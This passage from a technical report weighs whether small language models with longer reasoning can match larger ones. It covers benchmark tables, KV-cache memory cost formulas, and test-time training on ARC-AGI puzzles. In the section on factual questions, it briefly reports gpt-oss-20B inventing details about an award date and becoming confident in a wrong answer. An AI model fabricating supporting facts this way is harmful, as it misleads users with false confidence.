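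Training probably explains most of Inkling-Small's success. Thinking Machines Lab started training it later than Inkling, with a different mix of data and a revised recipe, and used Inkling as its teacher for part of the process. The company then added two weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. It reports that a preview version from before those two weeks scored 52.7% on Terminal-Bench, 11 points behind Inkling, while the released version, with the same number of parameters, scored 64.7%, about a point ahead.

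The extra training did not improve factual knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the preview scored 20.9%. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports 20.6% for the released version and 43.9% for Inkling. Artificial Analysis also found Inkling-Small less factually accurate, at 31% against 40% for Inkling, and considers this typical of models with fewer total parameters. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks at a bank, Inkling-Small scored 15.5% and Inkling 23.7%.

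A smaller model can match a larger one in the same family on reasoning without using more tokens. The smaller model doesn't necessarily gain more from each extra token, because its accuracy can be higher at both short and long output lengths without rising faster between them.

### Two sizes of gpt-oss at low and high effort

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists scores for two open-weight models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so we can calculate how much each gains from longer reasoning. The models have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, puts their active parameters at 4 billion and 5 billion, so they need nearly the same computation per token and differ mainly in how many parameters they store.

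| Benchmark | 20B, low to high | 120B, low to high | Gap at low | Gap at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 37.1 to 91.7 | 50.4 to 92.5 | 13.3 | 0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 37.4 to 60.7 | 47.9 to 62.4 | 10.5 | 1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 56.8 to 71.5 | 67.1 to 80.1 | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| Tau-Bench Retail (customer service) | 35.0 to 54.8 | 49.4 to 67.8 | 14.4 | 13.0 |
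| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 16.6 to 34.2 | 24.0 to 44.4 | 7.4 | 10.2 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 40.4 to 42.5 | 53.0 to 57.6 | 12.6 | 15.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4.2 to 10.9 | 5.2 to 14.9 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The scores for AIME, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are those without tools.

The largest change was on AIME, but it is mostly a ceiling effect. Higher effort eliminated similar shares of the two models' errors, 87% for the smaller and 85% for the larger, and left both near the maximum score. SWE-bench Verified is better evidence that the smaller model is catching up, because neither model was near the maximum. Higher effort there eliminated 37% of the smaller model's failures and 28% of the larger one's.

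The gap grew in the last three rows. The results don't split neatly by task type, since the gap moved in opposite directions on SWE-bench and Aider Polyglot, which both test programming. HealthBench is the clearest case of extra reasoning barely helping a small model. The small model's score rose by 2 points, and at high effort it was still more than 10 points below the larger model at low effort.

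The table gives the gaps at equal settings. If the smaller model writes more tokens at "high" than the larger one, an equal token budget would favour the larger model more than the table shows.

The gap between DeepSeek's V4 models also depends on the kind of task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the cheaper model, has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), summarising the company's description, reports that Flash can approach the larger V4-Pro on reasoning with a larger thinking budget, but remains behind on some knowledge-intensive and complex agentic tasks. Scores in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) fit this. At maximum effort, Flash had a rating of 3289 on Codeforces programming contests and Pro had 3348. On SEC-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software security tasks, Flash solved 30.9% and Pro 56.4%.

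The next version of Flash then overtook Pro on both measures, with a rating of 3471 and a security score of 62.8%. All three models ran at maximum effort, so the improvement came from a better model and not from a higher effort setting.

### Do small models gain the most?

In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (June 2026), Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis tested 13 open models that take both images and text, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They reported that small, capable models benefited most from extra computation. They contrasted this with earlier work on language models, some of it from 2023, which had found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained nothing from reasoning and sometimes got worse.

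The models in the study had no special training in long reasoning. In the baseline condition, they answered immediately. In the other conditions, the researchers asked them to think step by step or used more elaborate methods, such as voting over several solutions, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. The experiment therefore compares no reasoning with a little, whereas the Inkling and gpt-oss settings mostly range from a little reasoning to a lot.

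The study's results are more mixed than its conclusion suggests. The table shows results for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on WeMath (mathematics problems with images) and LogicVista (visual logic puzzles).

| Qwen3-VL | WeMath, direct | WeMath, step by step | Gain | LogicVista, direct | LogicVista, step by step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 35.5 | 55.9 | 20.5 | 32.6 | 38.0 | 5.4 |
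| 4 billion | 58.2 | 71.6 | 13.3 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 16.7 |
| 8 billion | 57.8 | 74.4 | 16.6 | 40.6 | 55.1 | 14.5 |
| 32 billion | 66.0 | 79.4 | 13.4 | 44.4 | 66.5 | 22.1 |

Longer reasoning helps the smallest model most on WeMath but least on LogicVista. The gap between the 2-billion and 32-billion-parameter models shrinks from 31 points to 24 on WeMath and grows from 12 to 29 on LogicVista. Voting over several solutions also narrows the gap on WeMath and widens it on LogicVista. The same happens in another family, InternVL-3.5, where the largest model gains most from voting on LogicVista.

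Three explanations could reconcile the study with the earlier work. One is a ceiling effect, which accounts for part of the WeMath result. The 2-billion-parameter model started with twice as many errors as the 32-billion one. Step-by-step reasoning removed 32% of the smaller model's errors and 39% of the larger model's, so the larger model improved more by that measure, even though the smaller one gained more points. A ceiling effect can't explain the LogicVista result, where every model had plenty of room to improve.

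Some small models gain nothing from longer reasoning because they don't follow the instruction to reason. Sammani and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision and SmolVLM2, two models for which other researchers had reported failures, and found that they often answered directly when asked to reason, which left the extra computation unused. The older Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, had a milder form of this problem. When asked to think step by step, it ran for about a third as long as the newer 8-billion-parameter model, and its LogicVista score fell by a point while the newer model's rose by 14.5. The old finding about small language models probably has a similar cause, since gpt-oss-20B, with only 4 billion active parameters, more than doubled its AIME score at higher reasoning effort.

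The effect of longer reasoning also depends on the task, and on some tasks it lowers accuracy. On RealWorldQA, which mainly asks what is visible in a photograph, several rounds of self-revision lowered the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's score from 69.7 to 49.7. Stopping its responses at 300 tokens recovered 10 of the 20 points it had lost. The researchers traced the problem to the models taking in most of the visual information early. Deleting the image from a model's memory after about 200 tokens hardly changed its accuracy. After that, the model reasons mostly from its own text, including any mistakes in it.

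The study's practical claim is that a small model with extra computation can replace a large one, but on LogicVista, Qwen3-VL 4B beats the 32B model only when the larger model has to answer at once. The 4B model then wins by 13 points with step-by-step reasoning, but it takes 5.9 seconds per question, compared with 0.2 seconds for the 32B model on the same hardware. When the 32B model can also reason, it scores 66.5 in 12.2 seconds, while the 4B model with voting scores 63.0 in 44.8 seconds. In this case the smaller model loses at equal running time as well as at equal effort, though it needs less memory.

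### Training a model to reason

Models of the same size can respond to longer reasoning in opposite ways. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models on AIME and GPQA problems, generating over 30 billion tokens. The paper gives their range as 7 billion to 235 billion parameters, but the smallest model in its results has 32 billion and the largest, DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion. The results therefore don't cover very small models, but they include four 32-billion-parameter models that were trained differently.

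The researchers divided the problems into easy and hard ones, and each model's solutions into short and long ones. On easy problems, all eight models were right more often in their short solutions. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its long solutions and 22% of its short ones. Length made no difference for QwQ-32B, which was right 58% of the time, or for DAPO-32B, which was right 5% of the time. The full DeepSeek-R1, about 20 times larger, was right in 48% of its long solutions and 61% of its short ones.

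Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement-learning algorithm explains the difference. DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called GRPO, which treats long and short solutions unevenly, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 with a different one. This explanation is plausible but rests on few models. The researchers class three models as benefiting from long reasoning on hard problems, but one of these, a 32-billion-parameter version of R1, gained only one point. Length limits could also explain some of the difference. The largest general-purpose Qwen3 model was much less accurate in its long solutions than in its short ones, but it could write only about 5,000 tokens, so it may not have finished many of the long ones.

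Beam search helped Liu and colleagues' small models on harder problems, but in Agarwal and colleagues' study it didn't help any group of models and often made their results worse. Agarwal and colleagues' version had no reward model. It kept the partial solutions to which the generating model assigned the highest probability, and those can still be wrong. With plenty of computation, a majority vote over complete solutions worked best for every group.

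The effect of training is even clearer in a comparison of two 70-billion-parameter models. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the general-purpose Llama 3.3 against a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. They gave the general model up to 256 attempts at each problem and combined the results by voting, by having the model score its own answers, or by having it revise them. It still scored lower than the reasoning model. The ICML 2026 version of the paper, *Think Deep, Think Fast*, reports that general models as a whole fell short of reasoning models even with an order of magnitude more computation.

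The researchers call this upper limit on a general model's accuracy the "reasoning floor". They also interrupted the reasoning models and made them answer immediately. As they allowed less reasoning, accuracy fell to about the level of the general models. The reasoning models' advantage therefore depended on the reasoning text itself, and training had taught them to write text that improved accuracy enough to justify the computation.

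Wang and colleagues write that general models can't rise above the floor however much computation they use. Their experiment included no trained verifiers, so it supports that claim only for methods without them, and they acknowledge that reward models might let general models catch up. Liu and colleagues' AIME24 results suggest that even a good reward model isn't enough on hard problems, since the 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions scored far higher without search than the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did with it.

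The floor separates models by training rather than size, so it can favour a small model. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) measured 19 open models on mathematics and science questions. Models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters often matched models with more than 30 billion by reasoning longer, and used less computation in total. But the comparison mixes older models with newer ones, and general models with those trained to reason. Some of the small models' success must come from reasoning training, which larger models could also receive.

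In *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which new facts can change a conclusion. Among models of similar size, those that reasoned longer tended to score higher, but larger models scored higher than smaller ones while writing less. A chart of score against length that didn't separate the models by size would therefore hide the benefit of longer reasoning.

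### When more tokens stop helping

Longer reasoning eventually stops improving accuracy. Prucs and colleagues found that scores rose roughly with the logarithm of computation and then flattened, sooner on grade-school arithmetic than on AIME or GPQA. Their curves connect different models, most of them tested at one setting, so they show where scores level off across models, not for any one model. Prucs and colleagues interpret the plateau as the point where the remaining problems are beyond a model's ability.

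Forcing a model to keep reasoning can make it less accurate. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) examined adding a word such as "Wait" when a model is about to finish. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. The paper's explanation is that extra thinking makes the final answers more varied. A little variety can help a model move from a wrong answer to the right one, but more variety also leads it away from right answers. Using the same number of tokens to generate several separate solutions and then taking a majority vote gave up to 20% higher accuracy.

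This is consistent with the rising scores of gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which learned in training to work at different levels of effort. A model that has learned when to stop differs from one that is repeatedly told to continue. Still, higher effort doesn't always raise scores. On a small airline customer service benchmark, gpt-oss-20B fell from 42.6 at medium effort to 38.0 at high, while gpt-oss-120B stayed at about 49. The drop may be noise, but one would also expect a drop if the smaller model made more mistakes over a long task.

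Such mistakes could widen the gap as tasks get longer. Suppose a task requires a series of correct steps, and a large model gets each one wrong 1% of the time and a small model 2%. If neither catches its errors, they complete 10 steps correctly 90.4% and 81.7% of the time, a gap of 8.7 points. Over 100 steps, the rates fall to 36.6% and 13.3%, and the gap grows to 23.3 points. Real models do catch some of their errors, which is a large part of what reasoning training teaches, so the decline is less steep in practice. But a small model has to catch a larger share of its errors to match the large one.

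Wrong answers also tend to be longer than right ones. Prucs and colleagues found this in 97% of the models they tested, and *Medmarks* found it in both sizes of gpt-oss. This doesn't show that length causes errors, because hard questions produce both long reasoning and wrong answers. In *Medmarks*, both gpt-oss models did better overall at high effort than at medium. The pattern does raise the cost per success, since a small model that fails more often also uses more of its tokens on failures.

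### Facts the model never learned

Extra reasoning helps least when a question depends on recalling a fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without access to search. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. Most of the other models showed no consistent improvement either.

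Several models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned longer. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that gpt-oss-20B answered incorrectly rose by 25 percentage points from low to high effort, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one case it guessed that a researcher had received an award "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details and became fairly sure of the date, which was wrong. Two models, Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on R1's solutions, made fewer errors with longer reasoning, but mostly because they declined to answer more often.

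Zhao and colleagues explain the lack of progress with information theory. Let A be the true answer to a question about an arbitrary fact, M the trained model and Y what it writes. The model can't look anything up, so Y can depend on A only through what training stored in M. It follows that

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; M),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If training left no trace of someone's birthday, the model has about a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right date, whether it writes ten tokens or ten thousand. A mathematics problem is different because the answer follows from the question, and a model can work it out with enough correct steps.

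The limit applies to what a model has stored, so reasoning can still help it retrieve or combine facts. On questions that require several facts, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20B gained 3 to 5 points when effort rose from low to medium, but nothing more at high. Switching from no reasoning to some can also help. But a small model can't reason its way to facts that only a larger model has stored, so a higher effort setting is unlikely to close Inkling-Small's 23-point deficit on SimpleQA Verified.

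Tools can get around the limit because a search engine or document supplies information from outside the model. The gpt-oss results on Humanity's Last Exam are consistent with this. Without tools, moving from low to high effort increased the larger model's lead from 1.0 to 4.0 points. With tools, the lead fell from 2.8 to 1.7 points.

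## Qwen3 models compared when memory costs are counted

Brown and colleagues' rule of two operations per parameter leaves out the time a chip spends fetching data from memory. In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) included that time and concluded that earlier studies had significantly overestimated small models. They mainly tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. These models differ mostly in size, because they belong to one generation and are all dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token.

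### What a model stores as it writes

A language model uses earlier text through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens to work out how relevant each one is, then averages their values, weighted by relevance.

The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in the KV cache. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read all of it to produce the next one. Producing token 10,000, for example, requires reading about 10,000 entries. Over an answer of L tokens, that adds up to roughly L²/2 entries, so an answer twice as long requires about four times as much reading.

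Small models have a large cache relative to their weights. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2026) lists the dimensions of the Qwen3 models. In every size, each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token, of 128 numbers each. The 0.6-billion-parameter model has 28 layers and the 32-billion one has 64, so the larger model stores only 2.3 times as much per token, although it has 53 times as many parameters. Sadhukhan and colleagues calculate that doubling a Qwen3 model's parameters increases its cache by a factor of only 1.18. For 32,000 tokens, the smallest model needs 3.5 GB of cache, nearly three times the 1.2 GB its weights occupy. The 32-billion-parameter model needs 8 GB, about an eighth the size of its weights.

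### The cost of an answer, term by term

Let P be the number of parameters, L the length of the answer in tokens, and D how many numbers the cache stores per token. If the prompt is short enough to ignore, Sadhukhan and colleagues' cost for one answer is

2PL + rDL² + IDL².

The first term is the usual two operations per parameter for each token. The second is the number of operations in attention, where r is a small number that depends on how many queries share each stored key. The third is the time spent reading the cache, expressed in operations. DL² is the number of bytes the chip reads, and I is the number of operations it could have done in the time it takes to read one byte. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) puts I at about 290 for Nvidia's B200, the chip that Sadhukhan and colleagues used as their reference, so the third term is far larger than the second.

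The formula has no term for reading the weights because it assumes a busy server. Such a server handles many requests in a batch and reads the weights once per step for all of them, so each request's share is tiny. Batching doesn't reduce cache reading per request in the same way, because every request has its own cache (Singh, 2026, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*).

Suppose the 14-billion-parameter model writes 8,000 tokens. With the same number of parameter operations, the 4-billion-parameter model could write 28,000 tokens (Sadhukhan and colleagues say 24,000). But the larger model's answer takes about 0.2 quadrillion operations for the parameters, plus the equivalent of 1.5 quadrillion for reading the cache. With the same total, the smaller model can write only about 9,000 tokens.

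The next table shows the cost of a 15,000-token answer from each Qwen3 model, calculated with the formula but without its small second term. Costs are relative to that of the 14-billion-parameter model.

| Parameters | Cache per token | Cost, parameters only | Cost with cache reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 112 KB | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| 1.7 billion | 112 KB | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| 4 billion | 144 KB | 0.29 | 0.86 |
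| 8 billion | 144 KB | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 14 billion | 160 KB | 1 | 1 |
| 32 billion | 256 KB | 2.29 | 1.65 |

When memory is counted, the smallest model uses about two thirds as many resources per answer as a model 23 times its size. In the earlier example with success rates of 1% and 10%, the small model needed about 10.5 attempts to match each attempt by the large one. At two thirds of the resources per attempt, it would need about seven times the resources to match the large model.

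These costs are calculated from the chip's specifications, not from timed answers, but one of Kim and colleagues' measurements supports them. With 2,000-token answers on an Nvidia A100, Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter model completed at most 2.9 requests per second, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model completed at most 2.64. The larger model has nearly three times as many parameters but the same size cache, and it was only 9% slower.

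The squared term also favours several short attempts over a single long one. Four attempts of 8,000 tokens need a quarter as much cache reading as one attempt of 32,000, but the right answer still has to be picked out.

### A threshold near 14 billion parameters

Sadhukhan and colleagues looked for the model that scored highest at each level of cost. In one experiment, they varied how long the models could reason about AIME 2024 problems. In the other, they varied the number of attempts and measured coverage, which assumes a perfect verifier.

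Up to 14 billion parameters, moving to a larger model was generally a better use of the budget than longer reasoning or more attempts. From 14 billion upwards, longer reasoning or more attempts were the better use until the gains ran out. Only the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models were worth running for more than 10,000 tokens, and the smallest model was the best choice only where accuracy was negligible. Choosing models by memory use as well as computation, instead of by computation alone, reduced the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three. The 14-billion-parameter model did best at almost every budget on AIME 2025 and on a sample of 50 LiveCodeBench programming problems.

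The threshold is less clear at small budgets. According to the main text, the 14-billion-parameter model beats the 4-billion one even at accuracies below 40%, but according to the appendix, the two alternate until accuracy passes 40%. The threshold also depends on how much more accurate the larger models are. The 32-billion-parameter model was only about 3% more accurate than the 14-billion one on AIME 2024, so there was little to gain from using it. The threshold might be higher in a family whose largest model was much better.

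In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen series, the threshold was 7 billion parameters. Sadhukhan and colleagues attribute this to the 7-billion-parameter model's unusually small cache, which takes 1.75 GB for 32,000 tokens, compared with 4.5 GB for Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model. The next larger model in the series has twice as many parameters but 3.4 times as much cache. The 14-billion-parameter threshold is therefore specific to Qwen3, and a different cache design can halve it.

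### Dividing a fixed amount of memory

Kim and colleagues studied the related problem of how to divide a fixed amount of memory between a model's weights and its cache. They could shrink the weights by quantization, which stores each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 and loses some precision. They tested more than 1,700 combinations of model size, precision, reasoning length, number of attempts and cache compression.

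They found a switch at about 4.2 GB of weights, the size of Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. Below that size, extra memory did more good when it went to the weights. Above it, extra memory did more good as room for longer reasoning, until accuracy levelled off. Two comparisons on LiveCodeBench show the switch:

| Total memory | Model and precision | Token budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
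| About 6.2 GB | 1.7 billion, 16-bit | 22,000 | 42.5% |
| About 6.2 GB | 4 billion, 8-bit | 14,000 | 61.7% |
| About 10.5 GB | 4 billion, 16-bit | 22,000 | 65.0% |
| About 10.5 GB | 14 billion, 4-bit | 6,000 | 26.8% |

In the second pair, longer reasoning lets a smaller model beat a larger one that uses the same memory. But the larger model had to run at low precision and stop early to fit, so this doesn't show that the smaller one would win if more memory were available.

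Majority voting over several answers was also worth the memory only above the threshold, because each answer needs its own cache. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters took up another 13 GB and improved accuracy too little to justify the memory. Liu and colleagues' small models relied on reward models of up to 72 billion parameters, so they would look much worse if memory were counted.

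The two studies put the switch at different sizes partly because Kim and colleagues count the memory that each model's weights occupy, which puts large models at a disadvantage, while Sadhukhan and colleagues leave it out. When Kim and colleagues divided that memory among 16 simultaneous answers, the 0.6-billion-parameter model was not the best choice at any memory budget. But when they timed the models on an 80 GB chip, the model with the best balance of speed and accuracy had 4 billion parameters, not 14 billion. Larger models leave less memory for simultaneous requests, a limit that the formula in *Kinetics* doesn't include.

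The studies have no authors in common, but both rely heavily on Qwen3 and AIME, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Kim and colleagues first released their study in October 2025, and the 2026 version adds more benchmarks and two more model families. The same pattern appeared in both new families, though the threshold varied. On the easier MATH-500 problems, the threshold fell to about the size of the 1.7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. To make answers longer, the researchers inserted "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish, which can lower accuracy. Their results may therefore understate the value of longer reasoning in a model trained for it.

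### One user on their own hardware

The case against small models is weaker when a chip serves only one person. In *SnowballCost*, Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) timed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answering one request at a time. A 128,000-token answer took 1.24 times as long as they would have predicted from short answers, and a million-token answer took 1.80 times as long as a straight-line projection from 131,000 tokens. In this setting, the squared term adds little to the time for a 15,000-token answer.

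The difference comes from reading the weights. With no other users' requests to share each read, the chip reads about 14 GB of weights for every token. The cache averages about 3.5 GB over a 128,000-token answer, a quarter as much, which fits the measured slowdown. For a single user, the cost of running a model is again roughly proportional to its number of parameters, and small models regain most of their cost advantage. Sadhukhan and colleagues acknowledge that small models may be more appropriate for local use.

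A single user can also make several attempts in little more time than one takes, because the chip can apply each weight it reads to all of them at once. In Galanti and colleagues' simplified model, a B200 can work on about 290 answers at once before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. One user making eight attempts is far below that limit, but 37 such users together would exceed it.

Galanti and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on four sets of programming tasks. The smaller model made eight attempts, used some of the tests to choose among them, and was scored on the rest. It scored 77.8% on MBPP+, against 77.9% for the larger model's single attempt, and beat the larger model by 0.4 to 6.1 points on the other three sets. It also finished 1.3 to 5.9 times faster on a B200 GPU and used less energy and about a quarter of the memory.

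As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the larger model had only one attempt, so it is fairer to compare coverage over 50 attempts by each model. On BigCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter model was 8.7 points behind with one attempt but only 1.4 points behind in coverage, so extra attempts almost closed the gap, given a good enough verifier. On LiveCodeBench, it was still 5.7 points behind after 50 attempts.

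Without ready-made tests, the smaller model has to write its own, which works less well. A 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model used its own tests to choose among eight attempts and came within 1.1 to 3.9 points of the larger model's single attempt. With 500 attempts, its own tests still often failed to tell correct programs from incorrect ones on BigCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of the tasks had no correct program among the 500.

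Galanti and colleagues also ran models on two Apple computers with 64 GB of memory. The 7-billion-parameter model needed two to four attempts to match one attempt by the 14-billion model, but it was still faster and used less energy on both machines. The 3-billion-parameter model needed 16 attempts on LiveCodeBench, so it was slower and used more energy than the model it was replacing.

All of these coding models write a program without long reasoning first, so each attempt needs little cache and running several in parallel takes little extra memory. Reasoning models would quickly lose this advantage. Even with Qwen3's smallest model, sixteen attempts of 30,000 tokens each would require 51 GB of cache, which is most of the memory in those Apple computers.

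Adding more chips may not help a small model either. In a preliminary study, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, found that using four chips instead of one made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model 1.7 times faster on average but made a 1.5-billion-parameter one slower.

### Designs that change the cache term

Small models also become competitive on busy servers if each new token doesn't require reading the whole cache. Sparse attention reads only a limited number of earlier tokens, so the resources needed for a long answer grow roughly in proportion to its length. If Qwen3's models read only 128 earlier tokens at each step, the 0.6-billion-parameter model would need about 16% of the resources the 14-billion-parameter model needs for an answer of equal length, instead of 65%. The 16% figure excludes the resources needed to select the 128 tokens.

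Sadhukhan and colleagues found that sparse attention made the models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters the best choice over a much wider range of budgets. That result assumes a perfect method of selecting tokens. They also built a practical version that selects whole blocks of tokens, and estimated that it let the smallest model handle about 26 times as much work on Nvidia H200 chips. They based this estimate on timings of individual layers, not of a complete server.

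Newer models already use such designs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for a text of a million tokens, compressed attention and lower-precision storage reduce the cache to about 2% of its size in a common older design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* combines compression with sparse attention in most of its layers. Costs calculated for Qwen3 therefore don't carry over directly to these models. A smaller cache benefits both large and small models, but small ones proportionately more, because the cache makes up a larger share of their cost.

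Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the formula's first term but not the cache. If Qwen3's 14-billion-parameter model used only a tenth of its parameters per token and kept the same cache, the formula's total for a 15,000-token answer would fall by only 7%. Prucs and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models were consistently more accurate than dense ones for the same computation. Their measure counts arithmetic, so it can overstate the benefit on a server where cache reading dominates.

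### Prices and energy use

Customers who pay by the token don't see these costs directly. Feng and colleagues note that a provider's revenue grows in proportion to the length of an answer, but generation time grows faster, so a very long answer can lose money. A small model that reasons at length can therefore be cheap for the customer even when it uses hardware inefficiently.

Measurements suggest that reasoning increases energy use by a larger factor in small models, but the comparisons are rough. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared reasoning models with other models of roughly similar size. Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model used 14.3 times as much energy as Google's Gemma 2 2B, while the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 used only 1.7 times as much as Mistral Large 3. The models in each pair came from different developers, and 89% of the small Qwen model's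 output was reasoning, so the length of its output may explain more of the difference than its size.

Results for newer models also depend on whether the length limit lets them finish their answers. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) looked for the models with the best scores for the energy they used. On a consumer graphics card, Qwen3.5 models with reasoning switched on were in that group only when the paper assumed that cut-off answers would have been right as often as completed ones. That assumption is generous, because it leaves out the energy needed to finish the answers and the hardest problems tend to produce the longest answers.

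## Tiny models trained at test time on the ARC-AGI puzzles

Most of the language models in the experiments so far had at least half a billion parameters. On a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, a model with only 7 million parameters scored higher than DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The smaller model's developer trained it on the worked examples that come with each test puzzle, so much of the computation went into adjusting its parameters for the test rather than into longer reasoning.

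### Puzzles with an unstated rule

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, that follow one unstated rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns in ten colours, and the solver gets two attempts (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

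Here is a very easy invented puzzle, with numbers for colours and slashes between rows:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 2 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 / 0 2 0 / 0 2 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 | 5 0 0 / 5 0 0 / 5 0 0 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 4 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 4 / 0 0 4 / 0 0 4 |
| Question | 0 0 0 / 3 0 0 / 0 0 0 | ? |

The rule is to fill the column that contains the coloured cell, so every row of the answer is 3 0 0. Real puzzles are harder, and each follows a different rule, so memorising the rules of old puzzles doesn't solve new ones.

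ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps this format but uses more complex rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark and an annual contest, gives agents no instructions, so they have to explore each game to discover its rules and goal.

People find the grid puzzles fairly easy. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that an average online worker solved 77% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and that roughly 75% of participants solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The foundation keeps some puzzles hidden and uses them for official scores.

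### Training on the puzzle's own examples

A language model can try to solve a puzzle from the examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Test-time training uses those same examples to change the parameters. The standard procedure for ARC comes from Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*:

1. The system holds back one of the puzzle's examples and treats it as a practice question, with the other examples as context. Three examples make three practice questions.
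2. It makes variants of each practice question by rotating or mirroring all the grids. Turning the grids above by a quarter turn changes the rule from "fill the column" to "fill the row", but one rule still fits every pair. With eight orientations, three questions become 24, and swapping colours makes many more.
3. The model predicts the outputs that the system held back. The system compares each prediction with the correct output and adjusts the parameters to make that output more probable, as in ordinary training.
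4. The adjusted model answers the real question in several variants.
5. The system reverses each rotation or other change, counts the answers and submits the most common ones.

The model never trains on the answer it is asked to predict. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) also resets the model between puzzles, so nothing it learns from one carries over to the next.

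Liu and colleagues' small models needed a reward model to estimate whether their steps were right. Each ARC-AGI puzzle includes correct outputs to learn from, although the final vote can still choose a wrong answer. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that earlier work found that temporarily updating a model's parameters works better than putting examples in the prompt on puzzles like these.

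Systems using test-time training won ARC Prize's contests in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 winners, a team called the ARChitects, scored 56.0% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly more than the 53.0% that *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists for OpenAI's o3 at medium effort. On the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, the two systems scored 2.5% and 3.0% respectively, but the paper treats scores below 5% on that benchmark as noise.

### Models that revise their answers in a loop

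The Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters, and *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) reports training it on only about 1,000 examples. HRM predicts the whole output grid without writing any reasoning text, then feeds its internal state back in and predicts again, up to 16 times. In each round, one small network updates often and another less often, which the company compares to the brain's fast and slow processing.

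Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. TRM works with the question x, its current answer y and working notes z, all stored as lists of numbers. Unlike the notes, the answer converts directly into a grid.

In one cycle, the network updates z six times, each time using x, y and the previous z. It then uses z to update y. Three cycles make one improvement step, and TRM takes 16 steps before it gives its final answer. That makes 7 × 3 × 16 = 336 passes through the same two layers, so the computation is as deep as a 672-layer network's.

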